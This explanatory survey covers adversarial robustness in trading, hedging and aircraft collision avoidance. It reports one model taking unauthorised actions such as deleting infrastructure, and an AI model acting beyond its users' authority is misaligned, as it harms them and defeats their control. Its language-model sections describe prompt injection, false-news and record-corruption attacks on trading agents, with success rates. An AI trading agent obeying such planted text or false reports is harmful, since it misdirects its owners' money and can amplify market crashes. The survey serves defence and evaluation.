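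Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker against a second learning program that controls those conditions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. At each of 200 steps, the market maker chooses how far below the current price to bid and how far above it to offer. The price then changes according to

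$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + b\,\Delta t + \sigma W_n$$

Here *Z*<sub>n</sub> is the price at step *n*, *b* is the drift (its tendency to rise or fall), Δ*t* is the length of a step, and σ*W*<sub>n</sub> is random movement. An order at distance δ from the price is filled at the rate

$$\lambda = A\,e^{-k\delta}$$

where *A* is how often other traders' orders arrive and *k* is how quickly the chance of a trade falls with distance. The adversary sets *b*, *A* and *k* within fixed ranges. With π for the market maker's strategy and ν for the adversary's, the goal is

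$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n (\Pi_{n+1} - \Pi_n)\Big]$$

where Π<sub>n</sub> is the market maker's wealth at step *n*, its cash plus the value of its shares. This is the min-max formula of adversarial training with the roles reversed, since wealth is something to maximise and loss something to minimise.

The adversary does the most damage through drift. If the market maker holds 10 shares for a whole session, the worst drift allowed costs it 50 units, most of what it normally earns. The adversary can see the market maker's holdings, and it learns to push the price down when the market maker holds shares and up when it owes them. The market maker responds by keeping its holdings close to zero.

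Spooner and Savani tested the trained market makers in the standard market with no adversary. The Sharpe ratio in the table is average wealth divided by its standard deviation, so a higher value means more return for the risk taken.

| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Randomly chosen markets | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
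| Adversary sets *A* only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary sets *k* only | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 |
| Adversary sets *b* only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary sets all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
| Randomly chosen markets, with a penalty for holding shares | 64.0 | 6.7 | 9.54 |

Training against the full adversary lowered the market maker's average wealth by about 3% and the standard deviation of its wealth by 44%. Training against an adversary that controlled only *A* or only *k* brought no benefit, because that adversary just made trades rare and the market maker learned nothing about the risk of holding shares.

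The result is less impressive given the last row of the table, where a simple penalty for holding shares, combined with random markets, achieved nearly the same Sharpe ratio without an adversary. Adversarial training produced a sensible rule that traders already knew. The method could be valuable in a more complicated market where nobody knows which penalty to write.

In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) trained a market maker against an adversary in a simulated market where each trade moves the price and makes further trades more likely for a while. The adversary controls these effects too, and the market maker uses an LSTM to help identify current conditions. They measured the average result in the worst 10% of sessions, which suits a method designed for bad cases.

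In a harsh market with upward drift and few orders, that figure was −4.9 after training in one fixed market, −1.4 after training in random markets, 4.5 with Spooner and Savani's method and 10.7 with the new method. But in four other markets with full figures, Spooner and Savani's method did worse than training in random markets, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Adversarial training seems to help most when conditions resemble the ones the adversary would choose.

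The new method had an LSTM and the other market makers did not, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from its adversary. The older method may also have had too little training. In the standard market it earned about 20 units in Yang and Xu's tests, compared with 65 in the original experiments under nearly identical settings.

*Robust Market Making* (2025) describes a variant in which the market maker can also decline to quote a price, an obvious way to avoid losses in a hostile market. Spooner and Savani had already warned that a sufficiently powerful adversary can teach a market maker to avoid trading altogether.

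### Hedging against shifted price paths

A bank that sells an option promises a payment that depends on a future share price. To reduce its risk, the bank hedges by buying and selling the share before the payment is due, so that gains on the share offset the payment. In deep hedging, a neural network trained on simulated price paths sets how many shares to hold at each date. If real prices behave differently from the simulation, the hedge may fail.

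*Adversarial Deep Hedging* (2023) set up a contest in which one network generates difficult price paths and another learns to hedge them. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, instead start from a standard market model and let an attacker shift its paths by a limited amount:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\eta \in B_{\delta}(\mu)} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \eta}\big[\,l(\theta; x)\,\big]$$

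The network has parameters θ, *x* is a price path, and *l* is the hedging loss. The market model generates paths from a distribution μ. The attacker replaces μ with a distribution η from the set *B*<sub>δ</sub>(μ), which contains every distribution within distance δ of μ. The distance is roughly how far the paths must move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

This limit applies to the combined change across all the paths, so the attacker can leave most of them almost unchanged and concentrate on those where a small shift does the most damage. He and colleagues adapted PGD to distribute the changes this way, then trained the network on both the original and the shifted paths.

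An ordinary hedging network's loss, measured as the average result in the worst cases, rose from 1.93 without an attack to 2.45 with a small shift (δ = 0.1) and 8.07 with a larger one (δ = 0.5).

Adversarial training helped more when training data was scarce. With only 5,000 training paths, it reduced the average loss on new paths by 54%, from 6.21 to 2.86. Among several networks trained on different sets of 5,000 paths, the worst network's loss fell by 66%, from 10.62 to 3.60. With 100,000 paths, the networks had losses of about 1.95 whether or not they were trained with attacks. The results were similar when the researchers changed the market model's parameters by up to 10%. Adversarial training therefore helped mainly by preventing the network from relying on chance patterns in a small sample.

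He and colleagues also tested the networks on real share prices from 9 March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting the markets. They compared a market model with fixed parameters to one with parameters drawn from a range of past values. The table shows profit or loss, with each share price scaled to start at 10.

| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
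| Fixed parameters | −2.26 | −0.98 | −2.09 | −1.28 | −4.34 |
| Fixed parameters, adversarial | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| Varied parameters | −0.83 | −0.85 | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| Varied parameters, adversarial | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Adversarial training helped a great deal for all five companies when the parameters were fixed. When training already used varied parameters, adding adversarial training made little difference, and two results were slightly worse. Each figure comes from a single price path, and all five paths begin in the same crash, so the results in the table are closer to one observation than to five independent ones.

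### A wrong model or a manipulator?

Both methods mainly protect against a wrong model of the market. The adversary in market making sets market conditions directly and for free, within ranges the researchers chose, whereas a manipulator has to place orders, pay for the ones that trade and eventually make a profit. The market maker also bases its decisions only on the time and its own holdings. Like the simulated traders who ignored the order book, it is immune to spoofing because it doesn't use that data, not because of its training.

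A market maker with few shares still has some indirect protection, because it loses little when the price moves, even if a spoofer moved it by deceiving other traders. Spooner and Savani point out that an adversary with all three controls could first make the market maker accumulate shares and then make the price fall, a crude form of pump-and-dump. In hedging, a manipulated price might fall within the attacker's allowance, but nobody based that allowance on what a manipulator could afford to do.

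Defending a model that reads the order book would require training it against an attacker that places and cancels orders in a realistic market, bears the costs, and keeps adapting as the model learns. The market simulators needed for this are improving. Bismuth and colleagues trained a model to continue a stream of Google stock orders, then trained it further against a second network whose task was to distinguish real orders from generated ones. This made the simulated market about 17% more realistic on a standard benchmark.

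In the work of Bismuth and colleagues, the "adversarial" opponent is there to make a simulator more realistic, not to make a trader lose money. The benchmark compares generated orders with real ones, but an attack test also needs the simulated market to respond realistically to the attacker's orders. Bismuth and colleagues list realistic market impact as a target for future training. Tests of trading agents built on language models, which take in news as well as prices, also lack this realistic response.

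### Knight Capital and the flash crash

The two best-known failures of automated trading had little to do with adversarial examples. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. The new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on, so the signal activated the old function on the eighth server.

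The eighth server did not register when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market. While handling 212 customer orders, it made about four million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

Adversarial training could not have prevented this loss, because the server correctly ran a program that should not have been installed. A check that all eight servers ran the same software would have caught the fault. An automatic limit on the firm's total position, which regulators now require, would have reduced the loss.

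The flash crash of 6 May 2010 arose from interactions among market participants. American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value and recovered within minutes. In a joint report that year, US regulators traced the fall to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

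High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. If 1,000 contracts change hands ten times, the volume is 10,000, and a program set to sell 9% of volume sells another 900. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fall stopped after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

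Each program followed its own rules, so testing any of them alone might have revealed nothing wrong. Adversarial training could help if the simulated market included such a selling program, but training each trader separately might make a crash worse. Spooner and Savani's market maker learned to keep its holdings close to zero. That protects the market maker, but if all market makers do the same in a crash, none of them will be willing to hold what others are selling.

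Manipulation may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao, who had placed about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a fall in prices. Wang, Hoang and colleagues recount that he allegedly changed or replaced the orders 19,000 times before cancelling them. Regulators blamed him for a significant imbalance in the order book, though later research questions whether he caused the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

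Sarao's spoofing is the only one of these failures that adversarial training is designed to address. Traders whose models had learned to discount false orders might have lost less to him, but the large selling program would still have followed its 9% rule.

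## Language models and the trading agents built on them

Price predictors and market makers work with numbers, so an attacker has to place orders or corrupt a data feed to mislead them. Newer trading agents also pass news and social-media posts to a large language model, which decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Anyone who can publish text that such an agent reads can try to influence its trades. The danger depends on how well language models resist text written to mislead them and whether larger, more capable ones resist it better.

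### Larger models are not always harder to fool

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* is the most direct test of whether larger models are more robust. The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, attacked two families of models. The Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text, so they differ mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were among the best of their size at the time.

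The researchers trained these models for six classification tasks: detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the less harmful of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words. For a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful requests that they should refuse. The researchers tested three attacks, each of which added a short string of text to the input. One picked the string at random, one used the model's gradients, and one built the string piece by piece without gradients. An attack counted as a success only if the model had handled the unaltered input correctly, so the small models' ordinary mistakes did not lower their measured robustness.

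The gradient attack on film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference for comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but they were no more robust on spam, and the effect on helpfulness was unclear.

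Accuracy on normal emails did little to predict this. The smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of them correctly. In their 2024 experiments, Howe and colleagues had also found that chance details of training, such as which of several nearby saved versions of a model they started from, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

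Only the refusal task showed a consistent benefit from size. Unlike the classifiers, the chat models in that task had received safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from the same number of safety examples. Part of the trend may simply reflect how often the models refused before any attack. The smallest refused only 56% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the largest, and a model that only just refuses a request is presumably easier to push into answering it.

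Adversarial training of the classifiers supports the researchers' explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and normal inputs. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more compute in total because each round took much more. Accuracy on normal inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers had lost several points.

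The protection was narrower than these figures suggest. During training, the hostile text always came at the end of the input. When the researchers moved it a little earlier, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. Similarly, KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on but not new variants.

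### When attacker and defender both double their compute

The researchers also measured how much compute an attacker needs as the defender spends more on adversarial training. They set the attacker's goal at a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the results for each model lie roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

Here *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training, *A* is the compute the attacker needs for each input, *s* is the slope of the line, and *c* depends on the model. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied.

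Suppose the slope is 0.5. If the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker needs 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41, times as much compute as before. An attacker who also doubles their compute then has 41% more than necessary, and the success rate rises above 2%. The defender has to quadruple the training compute to double the compute the attacker needs. After ten doublings on each side, both use 1,024 times as much compute, but the attacker needs only 32 times as much.

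The slope describes how the resources needed for attack and defence grow, but not which side needs more. A developer trains a model once, whereas the attacker in these experiments must spend resources again on every input. Defence can therefore stay within the developer's budget for a long time, even if its returns diminish.

Larger models might eventually favour the defender because they raise *c*. Suppose a defender with four times the compute moves to a larger model for which *c* is three times as high and the slope is still 0.5. The attacker then needs 3 × 4<sup>0.5</sup> = 6 times as much compute, so quadrupling its own compute is no longer enough. In the experiments, the lines shifted in the defender's favour as models grew.

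That trend is encouraging but a weak basis for a forecast. It comes from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters and from one method of attack, and a better method could reduce the compute an attacker needs by more than a larger model increases it. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Part of the attacker's extra compute is simply what it takes to run a larger model on each attempt.

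### Prompt injection in current models

Prompt injection is the attack that matters most for agents. Someone puts instructions into a model's input to make it disobey its developer or user. In a direct attack, the user types the instructions, while in an indirect attack they arrive in material the model processes, such as a web page, email or file.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The security company NeuralTrust describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as the lower-cost model and Luna as the fastest. The most capable model was therefore slightly easier to attack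 indirectly than the other two, though the differences are small.

Attack success rates also vary greatly with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

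If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have given the attacker a 79% chance. Reaching that rate took 200 attempts, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and others hardly at all. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the 17.8% figure implies, but a safeguard that still fails in more than half of cases is not enough for an agent that can spend money.

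Newer models have done better. Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, but was broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol and links this to new robustness training. The newer models are also more capable, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training. However, AISI found that developers' effort mattered far more than capability, which suggests that training had the larger effect.

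The low rates come from particular tests and do not show that the problem is solved. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* acknowledges that, by 2025, more than a decade of research had produced no defence that reliably withstands attackers who adapt.

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which might help it detect text that conflicts with its task. The same paper cites 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that more reasoning reliably improves robustness. Longer reasoning does not guarantee robustness, though, as GPT-5.6-Sol's failures in Li and colleagues' larger shopping catalogue showed.

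### False news instead of false instructions

A trading agent can be good at rejecting hostile instructions and still act on a false report, because it is designed to act on news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested this with a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Each day, the agent received market data and news about one of 15 American stocks and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker could only publish text that the agent would read.

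The experiments covered roughly 10,000 decisions in total. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. In the main comparison, false information succeeded 62% of the time, while text meant to override the agent's instructions succeeded 14% of the time. Two short false reports about company executives changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run. The decision never changed in 150 runs without an attack, so random variation does not explain the result.

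The agent seems to have responded more to how a report was written than to its content. In a small follow-up test, one false claim's success rate fell from 100% to zero when the researchers removed wording that made it sound credible.

They then repeated five of the strongest attacks on larger models, with five stocks. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | False company news | False market mood | False technical indicators | Several false sources | All five attacks |
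|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Two of the attacks used false company news, so the company-news column counts twice in the overall figure. Wang and Saxena suggest that GPT-4o rejected the false indicators because they contradicted the real ones in its input, whereas nothing in the market data contradicts a report that an executive has been arrested. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, resisted the false company news better but accepted the false indicators 60% of the time, which we would not expect from that explanation. Each attack was run only three times per stock, so the individual figures are rough, but they at least show that reasoning did not protect GPT-5 against every kind of attack.

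The way researchers present an attack can also make a model look immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when the test labelled it as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. Three other models, from OpenAI and Google, changed theirs 60% to 72% of the time.

An attacker can control an agent's trades without causing its owner a loss, because the result also depends on what the market does next. When the researchers replayed two months of trading in six stocks, repeated false good news made the agent commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power each time. Yet its owner finished $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost the owner $309 on average. A single false report made little difference in either direction.

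Other studies have measured losses more directly. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which altered headlines on a single day lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70 points. In another experiment, a program generated false financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. Of the false items, 69% reached the agent's decision stage and 26.7% changed the trade.

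### Dividing the decision among several models

Many trading systems divide the work among several copies of a model with different roles. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements against a single agent, using eight stocks and one example of each type of attack. In the first, a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to the trader. In the second, three analysts worked separately and another model combined their reports for the trader. In the third, three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided.

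| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer | 28% |
| Separate analysts with a combined report | 9% |
| Debate | 74% |

In every run, at least one analyst's output included the false report. When another model combined the separate reports, the trader received a more cautious summary and usually did not act. In the debate, the analysts tended to converge on the false story, so the trader received what looked like agreement among three independent sources.

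The 9% is promising, but Wang and Saxena did not redesign their attacks against that arrangement or measure whether it would ignore true breaking news, which may look exactly like an attack. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) planted false articles and posts in the sources that a team of agents used, and gave each role its own attacker. According to Wang and Saxena, it concluded that no arrangement was inherently robust.

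### Corrupted records and false holdings

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker more power. They replayed October's prices for about 100 large American stocks to agents that each started with $5,000, and corrupted one part of the system at a time. One type of agent chose its own steps and tools, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. The table shows returns for the month, first without the attack and then with it.

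| What the attacker corrupted | Agent that chose its steps | Agent with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with false news |
| Instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Stored record of trades | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Reported current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The largest loss came from a false report of the agent's own holdings. The fixed-step agent was repeatedly told that it owned a stock, so it kept selling. The system allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares, so the agent built up a large bet on a falling price while the market was rising. Its positions averaged about six and a half times its capital. The other agent was repeatedly told that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying. It happened to profit because the price rose, but it took more risk than it otherwise would have.

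Yan and colleagues describe the fixed-step agent's return under false news as close to normal, but it earned only about 1% without an attack in the other tests, so the comparison is unclear. They attribute its stability to "structural constraints" rather than an ability to recognise false information. The agent kept most of its money in cash and spread the rest widely, which limited the damage from any one mistake.

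These results cover a single month and exclude trading fees. Most of the attacks require access to the operator's systems, although anyone who can publish false news can carry out that attack from outside. Yan and colleagues did not test a defence.

### Hundreds of agents reading the same headline

A false report that costs one investor little can do much more damage if many agents act on it at once. Many agents use the same few models and news sources, so they may make the same mistakes at the same time, much as cars running the same software share a weakness. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, note that Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

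Researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares and a false headline about a regulatory investigation. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, and they usually sold everything.

The models also received hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold on a false press release from 2000 that had briefly cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion. Another hoax was a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when it received the original text, and most of its other answers mentioned the hoax. When the researchers replaced the president's name with his title, it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently recognised the original as a famous example from its training data rather than judged whether the report was credible.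 Luna nearly always held on that hoax, usually because the report needed confirmation.

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents traded one $100 stock according to these measured decisions. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the stock's true value, and each sale moved the price. With 400 agents, the false headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in every run. The agents held 120,000 shares in total and sold them within about four minutes. Selling the same number steadily over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%.

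The agents could also worsen a crash without an attacker. DeepSeek sold when prices fell and its position was losing money, so 400 agents using it deepened a 9.2% crash to 17.3%. The table shows how far the price fell on average with 400 DeepSeek agents under different controls.

| Control | False headline | Steady selling | Large crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
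| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Trading halt for agents with large losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes without waiting for the language model. The simulated version of the trading pause that American exchanges use never started in 300 runs with the false headline. With ordinary stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls far enough, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale triggered others.

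A crash would take many more agents in a heavily traded stock than in this thin market. Unsurprisingly, agents cannot deepen a fall once they have to stop trading. The useful result is that the freeze and the loss halt worked for all three models, and neither control had to judge whether the news was true.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Robust training tries to make a bad decision less likely, while a limit on an agent's authority makes it less costly. If an attack changes a trade with probability *p*, the agent commits an amount *V*, and the trade loses a share *m* of that amount, the expected loss is

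$$p \times V \times m$$

If a misled agent commits $16,000 and the trade loses 5%, an attack that succeeds 75% of the time causes an expected loss of $600. A defence that lowers the success rate to 9% reduces the expected loss to $72. A $1,000 limit on each trade reduces it to $37.50, even if the attack still succeeds 75% of the time. An adaptive attacker may be able to raise the 9% success rate by writing a better headline, but the trade limit would still apply. The attacker can repeat the attack, so the operator also needs a limit on total losses.

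The limit also reduces the profit from correct decisions in the same proportion. Wang and Saxena propose allowing larger trades only when stronger evidence supports the news behind them, but they did not test this.

False news is particularly hard to train against because the min-max formula assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the attacker changes the input. A picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after someone adds a patch, and an agent should ignore a stranger's instructions however persuasive they are. But a false report of an arrest can match a true one word for word, and the right trade depends on whether the report is true. Training on the text alone cannot teach a model to tell the two apart. At best, the model can learn to ask for confirmation, which has to come from outside the model. This may be why developers have made more visible progress against injected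 instructions than Wang and Saxena's results show against false facts.

For these reasons, I think limits on what a trading agent is allowed to do should come first, with robust training as a second layer. Limits also help when there is no attacker. NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions its users had not authorised, including deleting infrastructure, more often than its predecessor. Withholding the permissions needed for such actions would prevent them, while training the model to resist hostile text might not.

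The limits work only if they operate outside the model and use data the attacker cannot alter. An agent that checked a position limit against its own record of holdings would have failed in Yan and colleagues' test, because that record was false. The broker's record was correct, and a limit based on it would have stopped the selling long before the account lost 61%.

Published designs rarely include such limits. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which had released code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. In one, the stop-loss was only a value that the model wrote in its report, and another lacked the risk-control component described in its paper. Two ran code written by the model on the operator's own computer without isolation, so hostile text could do more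 than cause a bad trade. None of the seven could place real orders, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add the limits as well.

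## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving robustness instead of training for it

Researchers tested the defences in the earlier cases by attacking them, and new attacks often succeeded where older ones had failed. A mathematical proof of robustness would rule out any successful attack on the inputs it covers. The best-studied attempt at such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision.

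ACAS Xu's designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table needs more than two gigabytes of memory, too much for current aircraft electronics, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), dividing the table among many small networks made them about as fast as the table. The resulting 45 networks, an early prototype, need less than three megabytes in total. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system as using tables, and proposes a compact way of storing logical rules as an alternative to neural networks.

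The advice depends on seven quantities. Each network covers one combination of two of them, the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values) and the previous advice (five values). The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. The network scores five options ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

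Earlier safety work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations can rule out an error between the tested points.

### A safety property as inequalities

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a solver of the same name. Property 3 requires that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They defined that situation as

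$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction to the intruder and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. For every input in this range, the network must satisfy

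$$y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}})$$

where each *y* is the score of one option.

### How Reluplex splits cases

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). If the solver fixes each unit as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which it can solve with the simplex method, a standard algorithm. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup> on-off combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, too many to check one by one.

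A tiny network shows how a solver can avoid most of them. Suppose the input *x* lies between −1 and 1, two units compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* is their sum. To prove that *y* never exceeds 1, the solver searches for an input that makes *y* larger than 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so these bounds alone would allow *y* to reach 2.

The solver therefore splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, *x* is at least 0, so the second unit outputs zero and *y* equals *x*. If the first unit is off, *x* is at most 0 and *y* equals −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the property holds, and the solver doesn't need to split on the second unit. If the property had been that *y* never exceeds 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as *x* = 0.9.

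Reluplex delays splitting. It lets some units temporarily have inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every unit. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
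| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
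| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | not reported |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues also tested adversarial robustness around five inputs. For three of them, they proved that changing each network input by up to 0.1 could not alter the advice. For the other two, the solver found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

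Solvers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools each answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since the tools ran on graphics processors.

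### When the specification is wrong

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind these failures was later judged acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advice, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

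A solver can't tell whether a specification is too strict or too weak. A weak one is more dangerous because the solver proves it, whereas a strict one produces a counterexample that someone can examine.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Property 3 is weak because its proof guarantees only that the network advises a turn, not that the turn prevents a collision. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at equal altitude they would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn would move the turning aircraft only about 20 feet sideways.

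In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined complete encounters. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the encounter could have begun outside the system's range. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed any near-collision they found on the original networks without rounding.

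This usually found a real near-collision in under a minute, even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. In one encounter, the network turned the aircraft back toward the intruder's path when it was already moving away.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes, but it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. With the original networks, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

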